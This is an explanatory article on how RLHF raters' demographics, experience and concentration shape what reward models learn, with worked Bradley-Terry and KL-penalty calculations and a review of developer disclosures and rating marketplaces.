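# How experienced professional raters shape the preferences that reward models learn

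## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. A developer pays people to compare answers, fits a second model, called the reward model, to their choices, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers took up the method because a single correct answer rarely captures qualities such as tact or a helpful tone. Another reason, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

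The people who compare the answers, called raters, are usually paid. Some have judged thousands of answers, some take paid surveys most weeks, and some use chatbots far more than most people do. The question is whether raters like these judge AI answers differently from ordinary users of the finished chatbot and, if so, what the reward model learns as a result.

### One comparison from start to finish

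Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of crowdworkers' ratings of answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was true as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

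Each training example then contains a prompt, two answers and a mark beside one of them, but not the rater's reason. GPT-4's reply correctly named Ramaphosa (Zuma left office in 2018), but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could learn to favor any of these traits if enough of the preferred answers share it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

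Companies collect such comparisons in bulk. For its Llama 2 chatbot, Meta had each rater write a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and choose one according to Meta's criteria (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The rater also marked how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons. OpenAI worked on a smaller scale for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that brought the method to general-purpose assistants. Its raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors covered some 33,000 prompts. If they had shared the work evenly, each would have ranked answers to more than 800 prompts and read over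 3,000 answers, so raters become experienced even on a small project.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that a rater picks A. Adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

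Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. During training, each comparison produces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores the two answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

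In a simplified case from Liu and colleagues, the reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and raters' tastes end up in the weights. Fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers being compared. If length is one of the features, and raters tend to pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers, the weight on length comes out positive. The model then adds to the score of every long answer, including answers on subjects that no rater saw. Real reward models use thousands of features that nobody chose by hand, but the same logic applies.

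In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Touvron and colleagues also used a simpler procedure, in which they drew several answers to the same prompt, kept the one with the top score, and trained the chatbot on it. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the chatbot's answers. If raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, the gap in score is only 0.2 points, but a reward model that has learned this preference will rank the longest of ten equally good drafts first every time.

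Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO). Raters still influence the result, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO also leaves open whose preferences count when different people's preferences are combined. A bigger change is the growing use of rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

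### A formula with no place for the rater

The training penalty depends on the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not on who made the choice. A first-day rater's choice counts the same as that of a full-time contractor in her second year, as if both had the same preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes this as the classical assumption that all raters share a single reward function, and instead gives each type of person a separate function. When raters' preferences differ, the standard method fits one score to some blend of them.

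Ghafouri and colleagues break the assumption into three parts: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept that this is a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better, but think it often fails for judgements about values. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out. These are scores for prompts rather than choices between answers, but they show that the pooled verdict can depend on which raters are included.

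InstructGPT provides some evidence that one contractor's preferences can substitute for another's with little loss. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The researchers also split the training raters into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the group left out, compared with 72.4% in the groups they had trained on. But both sets of raters came through the same hiring firms, and the results don't show whether contractors' preferences match those of users. Because of cost, only one rater judged most comparisons, so the data contain little record of disagreement.

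### Selection, conditioning and instruction

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A has 300 words, with headings and a bulleted list, while answer B is two plain sentences. Both are correct. Ordinary users split evenly between them, but experienced raters pick A 70 times in 100. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices would score A about 0.85 points higher than B, whereas one fitted to the users' choices would score them equally.

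Raters' scores reflect real preferences, even though the raters make up the numbers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores that 1,396 PRISM participants gave, on a scale from 1 to 100, to different answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, and one with a similar increase in lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length, and those differences were stable. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. A change in the mix of raters could therefore change what a reward model learns about length.

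Experienced raters may lean towards A because of selection. People who enjoy long, structured text may be more likely to apply for rating work and to stick with it, while those who find it tedious quit in the first week. In that case, the raters who remain would have liked answer A before they rated anything, and the work didn't change their taste.

Conditioning means that the work itself changed the raters. The term comes from survey research, where *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes panel conditioning as the learning effect that taking part in repeated surveys has on participants. Conditioning can change a rater's choices in either direction. A rater who started out indifferent might discover after a thousand comparisons that headings let her check an answer in half the time, and drift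 towards A, or she might grow sick of bulleted lists and drift towards B. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) also separates a change in what people think from a change in what they report. Our rater may still like short answers at home but pick long ones at work out of habit, and the reward model receives the same click as it would if her taste had changed.

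Developers can shape raters' choices through guidelines and screening. The guidelines may tell raters to reward thorough, well-organised answers, or a screening test may pass only the applicants who already do so. A rater may then choose an answer because the job requires it, even if she would prefer a different one for her own use. Ouyang and colleagues think their instructions partly explain why InstructGPT gave hedged answers to easy questions. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. When the finished model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. They call for more study of how instructions affect the data and the model.

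The remedy depends on which of these is the cause. Hiring different people would help with selection, but it would do little about conditioning if the new raters drifted the same way within months. Neither hiring nor rotating raters would fix a bad guideline.

### Designs that tell them apart

The easiest study compares new raters with veterans, but it can't separate the effects of several differences between them. Veterans are the people who stayed, they have done more rating, and they have absorbed more of the developer's guidance. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, has a similar problem. It had no fresh sample for comparison, so it related the number of survey waves each person had completed, up to 23, to signs of carelessness such as failed attention checks. But people who completed 23 waves probably differed from recent recruits from the start, at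 least in patience.

Following the same people over time deals with that, because a rater's original taste cannot explain why she chooses A more often in her sixth month than in her first. But developers can revise the guidelines during those months, and the answers can change as the chatbot improves. Touvron and colleagues, for example, collected their comparisons in weekly batches from successive versions of the model. A careful study would show raters the same pairs under the same guidelines at both dates, though it would still lose everyone who quit in between.

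Halpern-Manners avoided the quitting problem in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that in 2006 began a series of panels, interviewing the same people up to three times at two-year intervals. He compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people on their second interview with those of 1,581 people on their first, and counted the newcomers only if they came back in 2010, so that both groups had shown the same willingness to return. An equivalent study of rating work would compare raters in their seventh month with new hires who are still there six months later. It would not separate the effect of experience from that of the developer's guidance unless both groups had received the same amount.

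Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure conditioning. Cornesse and colleagues studied a German online panel whose members normally took a survey every two months. A randomly chosen 5,598 members received extra weekly surveys for 16 weeks, while 799 stayed on the usual schedule, so the groups did not differ systematically beforehand. Every member had already been invited to at least ten regular waves, so the experiment measures the effect of more experience on people who already had plenty. A first encounter with surveys could have a different effect. A developer could test the effect of early experience on raters by randomly assigning half of its new hires to 2,000 comparisons without guidance and the other half to unrelated work, then showing everyone the same test pairs.

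Researchers can also isolate the effect of instruction by randomly assigning raters to different guidelines. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) used random assignment to compare task layouts, with 917 crowdworkers labelling tweets as hateful or offensive. To measure the effect of selection, a researcher could show the wine-stain answers to new recruits before any training or practice, and to a random sample of users at the same time. Any difference between the two groups' preferences could only come from who signed up.

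Researchers who study rating can borrow the survey studies' designs more safely than their results. Practice may affect raters differently from survey participants, because raters judge a text in front of them, while survey participants mostly report on their own lives and opinions.

### Experience of what?

"Experienced" can mean at least three things in this field: having done a lot of rating, using chatbots every day, or knowing the subject of the answer. A person can have one kind of experience without another. For example, a retired teacher who has compared ten thousand answers may not use chatbots in her free time, and an oncologist may never have used one.

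Studies often don't separate the different kinds of experience that raters have. The human judges in *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automatic evaluators of AI agents, were three software engineers and three computer science researchers who had built such agents or used them for software development. If their verdicts differed from the public's, nobody could tell whether the cause was their knowledge of software or their familiarity with AI. PRISM is more helpful because it records familiarity with language models separately. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, 28% called themselves very familiar and 10% not familiar. These figures still don't show how many paid tasks each crowdworker had done before.

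The three can lead to different choices between the same two answers. A textile chemist might reject the long answer about the wine stain because following its fourth bullet point would set the stain. A daily chatbot user might choose the short one because she knows she can ask a follow-up question. A practised rater might choose the long one because detailed answers scored higher under her last project's guidelines.

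## Who supplies the ratings and how they differ from the public

The most detailed public records of who rates AI answers date from 2019 to 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing their training methods as research. Developers have disclosed much less since. The old records show how a developer can come to rely on a few dozen very experienced people, sometimes without intending to, but they can't establish who rates answers for a 2026 model.

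### Hiring for agreement

In 2019 OpenAI bought its comparisons from Scale AI, a company that supplies raters. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own, as they describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The raters still often chose differently from the researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that when picking the best of four answers, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random picking would give 25%. The researchers also thought it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that had trained it, because the model could do well by exploiting quirks in how those people rated.

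For its next project, which trained models to summarise text, OpenAI put more work into the raters, giving them detailed training, a way to ask questions and feedback on their performance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Raters were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would already give 50% agreement, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. The researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, but on about 95% of the ones they had discussed. This suggests that some of the raters' agreement with the researchers came from discussion, since raters in regular contact with a developer have similar conversations as part of the job.

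By 2022 OpenAI was testing whether candidates agreed with its researchers before hiring them as raters. Ouyang and colleagues found candidates for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and through Scale AI, and gave them four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. On both tasks, the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, looking for an average of about 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as guides and made the final choice by judgement.

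The ranking test bears most directly on taste, since a candidate could fail it just by liking shorter answers than the researchers did. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), it is standard practice for developers to check whether raters agree with each other and with experts, and to keep the ones who agree with the experts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this kind of screening suits raters whose job is to extend the developer's judgement to new cases, but not raters who are supposed to represent the public.

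Screening did not make the raters agree with one another more often. OpenAI's screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened second group agreed 77.3% of the time.

None of the four tests required previous rating work. Raters gained their experience on the job, because OpenAI chose to keep the team small. Ouyang and colleagues explain that close communication is easier with a few full-time contractors, but acknowledge that such a group does not represent the people who will use the model. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's early customers, who were also an unusual group. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

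### Anthropic's most prolific raters

Anthropic also ended up with a small group of raters, which it recruited through Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it invited American workers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. It sought workers with MTurk's Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on earlier tasks, so these raters were already practised at paid online work, though not necessarily at rating chatbots.

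Roughly 20 of the workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed only these 20, judging how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project. This method would have missed workers who rated well but rarely.

The datasets that Bai and colleagues describe contain about 162,000 comparisons in total. If 20 workers made 80% of them throughout, each made about 6,500 on average, but this is a rough estimate because the pool changed during the project. Later, about 30 select workers, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, received the high-priority tasks. MTurk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, and the roughly 15 MTurk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons.

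Bai and colleagues did not screen these raters for agreement with the researchers, and later found that the raters matched the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The raters were also younger than the wider pool. None of the 28 select workers who answered a survey was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the 115 other workers who answered it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

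Anthropic's researchers also talked to the select group daily on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss hard cases and suggest more advanced things to try, such as asking the model why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. They discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues thought this might have led workers who had done the task many times to drift towards more esoteric conversations. If so, experience affected the questions in the dataset as well as the choices between answers.

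Bai and colleagues also describe a common way to check raters' work, though they found it hard to use with open-ended chats. Researchers carefully judge a small set of "golden" examples, mix them into everyone's work, and compare each rater's judgments with their own and with those of other raters. This rewards new raters for agreeing with more experienced ones, so people hired for their fresh opinions may adopt those of the existing raters.

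In other datasets, too, a few contributors did most of the work. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Aya, a multilingual collection of training examples with about 3,000 contributors from 119 countries.

### What developers disclose now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how each developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. The documents gave a fair amount of detail about the rating task but little about the raters. OpenAI described its hiring for InstructGPT but published nothing about hiring for GPT-4 or its successors. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference comparisons.

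Disclosure has not improved much since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, confirms that workers on outside platforms still help improve the company's models by choosing between answers and testing the models' safety. Its paragraph on these workers covers pay and working conditions, but not how many people took part, how the platforms chose them or how much rating they had done before.

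Developers have handed some of the judging to AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used a model's judgements, guided by written principles, for harmlessness. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on such model-generated data, and notes that the French company Mistral limited this stage of training for its Magistral model to problems with verifiable solutions. Anthropic mentions synthetic data in its 2026 card but gives no proportions. Without them, outsiders can't work out how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human raters, from AI feedback or from checkable rewards.

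Raters still have some influence when models are trained with AI feedback. The helpful models that Anthropic started from in 2022 had already learned from human comparisons, so preferences they picked up from raters could survive later training.

### Marketplaces, voters and feedback buttons

Contractor teams like OpenAI's are one source of ratings. Another is Prolific, a British marketplace where academics and companies post paid studies. Anyone on Prolific may rate AI answers in an ordinary study, but the company also sells access to a more exclusive group of "AI taskers". According to Prolific's *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand*, it picks them from participants who have consistently given fast, accurate and thoughtful responses. This rules out newcomers, who have no such record. Those picked then take a 60-minute exam, which includes ranking the outputs of language models.

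Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, a help page for customers, describes the individual tests. In the "comparative reasoning" test, candidates choose the best of several AI answers and justify the choice according to a set of criteria. In the writing test, they explain step by step how to do something, such as preparing a drink, and lose marks if the instructions are incomplete or badly ordered. People who annotate images, video or audio qualify through similar work they have already done on Prolific.

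These tests make sense if a customer wants careful work, but they could also select for taste. Someone who earns top marks for writing complete, well-ordered instructions may well like a 300-word answer about a wine stain, although Prolific's pages contain no evidence of this. The company claims that its taskers stick to a customer's criteria "without drifting over time", but gives no figures. It recommends higher pay for this group and advertises them for RLHF, which suggests a market for specialist raters but doesn't show how far developers have moved away from general ones.

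Chatbot Arena relies on unpaid visitors to its website, who type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, criticise it for relying on self-selected voters and on judgements that often follow only a brief exchange. All three work for Prolific, which sells an alternative, but the point about self-selection is hard to dispute. Kirk and colleagues note that coding, software and other practical tasks dominate the prompts, as one might expect on a site popular with AI developers. They also note that the published Arena data has no information about the voters. Nobody can therefore use it to check how many are heavy chatbot users, but people who seek out a site for comparing chatbots have probably used one before.

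Feedback buttons inside chatbots, usually a thumbs up and a thumbs down, can collect ratings from people who would never apply to be raters. Heavy users are still overrepresented. If everyone rates one answer in a hundred, someone who reads 30 answers a day leaves about nine ratings a month, while someone who reads 30 a month leaves about one every three months. A developer could limit the imbalance by capping the number of ratings taken from each user. Ouyang and colleagues capped prompts this way, taking no more than 200 from any one customer account.

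### How much raters use chatbots

PRISM, the dataset behind the South African president example, is unusual in recording who its raters were. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork platform in November and December 2023. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Nearly all then talked to a selection of 21 models. They started each conversation with their own prompt, which four models answered. They scored all four answers and continued with the highest-scoring model, which offered two replies at every later turn.

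PRISM asked participants to divide their conversations between three kinds of topic: anything they liked, something involving their values, and something controversial. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, or about 46 answers per person. The workload was far lighter than in the commercial projects. A typical participant spent 70 minutes on the whole task and was paid £9 an hour, while Anthropic's busiest raters made thousands of comparisons.

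Kirk and colleagues sought a broad range of participants rather than a sample that exactly represented the world. They matched their British and American samples to the census but did not claim they were fully representative, because the samples were small and came from a limited pool of digital workers. They also linked every score to the participant's anonymous ID and profile.

Kirk and colleagues report that 84% of participants had used a language model before the study, counting models built into other products, and 15% had never used one. 7% said they used one every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. The most common uses were getting an overview of a research topic (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and help with programming (27%).

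A much smaller share of the general public had used these models. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,123 American adults in February and March 2025, and the share in its title was about double that of summer 2023. This suggests that fewer than one in five American adults had tried ChatGPT a few months before the PRISM study began. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since PRISM drew people from many countries and counted models other than ChatGPT, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

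Pew's sample also represents the public better than most. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being invited, whereas Prolific's members sign up on their own. Even Pew's members are a little unusual, because they have agreed to take surveys regularly. ChatGPT use in 2025 also varied widely by age and education. Among adults under 30, 58% had used it, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over, and people with postgraduate degrees were almost three times as likely to have used it as people with no education beyond high school. Chatbots have spread a great deal since then, so raters and the public probably differ less in whether they have used one, but they could still differ in how heavily they use them.

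### The same questions on two panels

The most direct comparison between Prolific's members and a broader sample comes from the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation. In November and December 2024 it gave its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to two groups of American adults. Prolific supplied 1,510 people through its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The polling company Ipsos recruited the other 1,099 through its own panel and several others, with quotas that also covered region, education and income.

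The Prolific group had much more experience of AI:

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Had had a conversation with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% |
| Had talked about AI or robots with friends or family | 59% | 34% |
| Had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI | 32% | 15% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Owned an AI or robotic device | 43% | 29% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI or robots | 16% | 48% |

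The Ipsos figure of 29% for conversations is close to the 34% of adults who told Pew a few months later that they had used ChatGPT. The surveys asked different questions, but on this point the Ipsos group looks much more like the public than the Prolific group does.

The Prolific group was also more liberal, less religious and better educated than the Ipsos group (just over half had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39%). It was poorer too, with 6% reporting an income of $100,000 or more, against 47% of the Ipsos group and 39% in the census.

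Even after the researchers weighted both groups to match the census, the groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, but some of these differences were substantial. For example, 66% of the Ipsos group supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific group. People on Prolific were also less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11% against 17%), showed less moral concern for AI, and saw it as less of a threat.

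An obvious explanation is that Prolific has a different mix of people, and that their familiarity with AI in particular changes their opinions. The researchers tested this on six broad attitudes using Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into a part that their different make-up would predict and a part left over. They counted traits such as age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI as make-up.

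Differences in the two groups' traits explained very little of the gaps in their attitudes. They accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 7.6% of the gap in caution about developing sentient AI. For the other four attitudes, their contribution was negative, meaning that people on Prolific scored lower than the Ipsos group even though their traits predicted higher scores. The researchers concluded that adjusting for traits, or picking only Prolific members with little exposure to AI, would probably not reproduce the Ipsos results. Something else about the people on Prolific, or about being on Prolific, contributed to the gaps. This could be their experience of taking many surveys, but the published breakdown does not include that trait.

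The comparison has two large limits as evidence about rating. First, it measured attitudes to AI rather than choices between answers. Someone who doubts that AI could ever suffer might prefer a chatbot that denies having feelings, but her doubts are little help in predicting which answer about wine stains she would pick. Second, the Ipsos group also came from commercial panels, which have professional respondents of their own. The survey therefore compared two groups of people who take surveys for rewards, and it can't show how much either group differs from people who never take them.

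### A large test of preferences on Prolific

For their HUMAINE project, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific to compare answers from 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. Participants then chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness.

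People could take part more than once, but few can have done so often. The project collected 119,890 judgements at five per conversation, or about 24,000 conversations, which is barely more than one per participant. So no small group of prolific raters could dominate the results the way one did at Anthropic. Participants may still have had plenty of practice from other studies on the site.

Age made the largest difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants. Older people also called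 ties somewhat more often, in 12.5% of overall verdicts, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change which model looks best, but weaker evidence about the effect of experience. Pew Research Center found that older people use chatbots less, so some of the age difference could be a difference in familiarity. Petrova and colleagues analysed age, ethnicity and politics but not chatbot use, so they could not separate the effects of age and familiarity. Either way, a developer whose regular raters are all under 55, as Anthropic's select workers apparently were in 2022, should expect to miss some of what older users like.

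Petrova and colleagues corrected their overall ranking by post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that chosen traits match their known shares in the population. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a general score, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. To estimate the score for the whole population, they average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in the census. If a chatbot is popular with young people and the sample has too many of them, the correction lowers its score.

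Reweighting works only if the people sampled from each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose half of all people over 55 prefer a chatty model to a terse one, but 70% of the over-55s on Prolific do. If the sample has too few over-55s, reweighting counts each of them more, which gives the unrepresentative 70% figure more influence on the result. The AIMS results suggest that this is a practical concern, at least for attitudes, since the Prolific and Ipsos groups still disagreed after weighting. Weighting by education or chatbot use as well might help a little, but no set of weights can correct for membership of Prolific itself, because all 23,404 participants were members and there are no non-members to weight more heavily.

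## What the mathematics says when a few raters supply most of the data

Every comparison counts equally, so raters who make more of them, like Anthropic's 20 or so busiest workers in 2022, have more influence on the reward model. Theoretical work often sets this problem aside. For example, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that each sampled user makes the same number of comparisons. Without that assumption, a group's influence depends on how many comparisons it makes, and a small group can decide which answer scores higher.

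### One pair of answers

Take the wine-stain answers again, the long, formatted A and the short, plain B. Suppose this time that ordinary users lean towards B and pick A only 40% of the time, while experienced raters still pick A 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

Suppose raters judge this pair many times and pick A in a fraction p of the comparisons. Write d for A's score minus B's, and σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater picks A. The average training penalty is then

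−p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest when σ(d) equals p. In other words, training pushes the predicted probability towards the rate at which raters actually picked A. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-odds of the pooled rate, which is the average of the groups' rates weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. If experienced raters make a share s of the comparisons, the pooled rate is p = 0.7s + 0.4(1 − s).

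When experienced raters supply 80% of the comparisons, the pooled rate is 64% and A scores 0.58 points higher than B. If experienced raters make up only 10% of users and supplied the same share of the comparisons, the pooled rate would be 43% and A would score 0.28 points lower than B. A scores higher only when experienced raters supply more than a third of the comparisons. Individual preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the 80% share would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

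"Wrong" here means different from what users would choose. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) likewise define the target as the fraction of users who would prefer one answer to the other. They tested a widely downloaded reward model on 150 pairs of answers, asking three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only at 0.57 when several answers could be correct. The test was small and relied on guesses about the public, but it suggests that reward models are less reliable where tastes matter more.

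### How training enlarges the difference

A gap of 0.58 points sounds modest, but the next stage of training can make it decisive. The penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot usually uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. For two answers, it comes down to

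new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength)

If the penalty strength is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving A 64% of the time, as often as the raters picked it. A strength of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so odds of 64 to 36 become about 315 to 1 for A, and odds of 43 to 57 become about 17 to 1 against it.

| Experienced raters' share of comparisons | Pooled rate for A | Score gap | Final odds with a penalty of 0.1 |
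|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | −0.28 | 17 to 1 for B |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 | 5 to 1 for B |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | even |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 7 to 1 for A |
| 80% | 64% | +0.58 | 315 to 1 for A |
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 | 4,800 to 1 for A |

So a chatbot trained on the 80% mix would almost always give the formatted answer, although 60% of ordinary users prefer the plain one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, with no penalty. If just over half of raters prefer one of two answers, the chatbot gives that answer every time, and a tiny change in the mix of raters can switch it completely to the other.

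These odds show the direction and rough scale of the effect, but they are not a forecast. A real chatbot chooses among a vast number of answers, and its training may stop well short of the optimum. Real reward models are also rarely trained on enough judgements of one pair to learn its pooled rate, so they have to generalise from other pairs, and they do this less conservatively than the formula implies.

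Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied this with MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs that four raters each judged. They trained a reward model on the majority verdicts and measured the probability it gave to its preferred response in each test pair. The average was 0.80 when raters had disagreed and 0.79 when they had largely agreed. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.66 and 0.67, which were still nearly equal. In the contested MultiPref examples that the researchers analysed by hand, length was one cause of disagreement in 38% and formatting in 20%. A and B differ in these traits, and a reward model may strongly favor a particular length or format even when its raters were divided over it.

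### Consistent raters have more influence

A group can also gain influence by choosing more consistently. Suppose experienced raters supply 30% of the comparisons and pick A 90% of the time, perhaps because they all learned the same guidelines. Ordinary users supply the other 70% and pick A 35% of the time. A is then picked in 51.5% of all comparisons, so it gets the higher score even though the group that prefers B made more than twice as many comparisons.

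The experienced raters' choices are 40 points from an even split, and because they supply 30% of the comparisons, they raise the pooled rate for A by 12 points. The users supply the other 70%, but their choices are only 15 points from even, so they lower the rate by 10.5. If users had preferred B as consistently as the raters preferred A, B would have won easily.

However, the experienced raters' consistency gives them less influence than the strength of their preferences might justify. If their 90% rate of choosing A reflects how much they care, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a score gap of 2.2 points in favor of A, and the users a gap of 0.6 points in favor of B. Weighted by share of comparisons, these gaps average 0.23 in favor of A, but fitting the pooled data gives only 0.06. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove a general version of this result for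 reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features, assuming that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted model gives most weight to people whose choices are uncertain, and almost none to people who always choose the same way.

They also show that this can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of people prefer an option by 1 point and 30% dislike it by 10. The first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so the pooled rate is 51%. The option therefore gets a positive score, although its average value to people is −2.3. A perfectly representative set of raters would not help, because the problem comes from how the method pools their choices.

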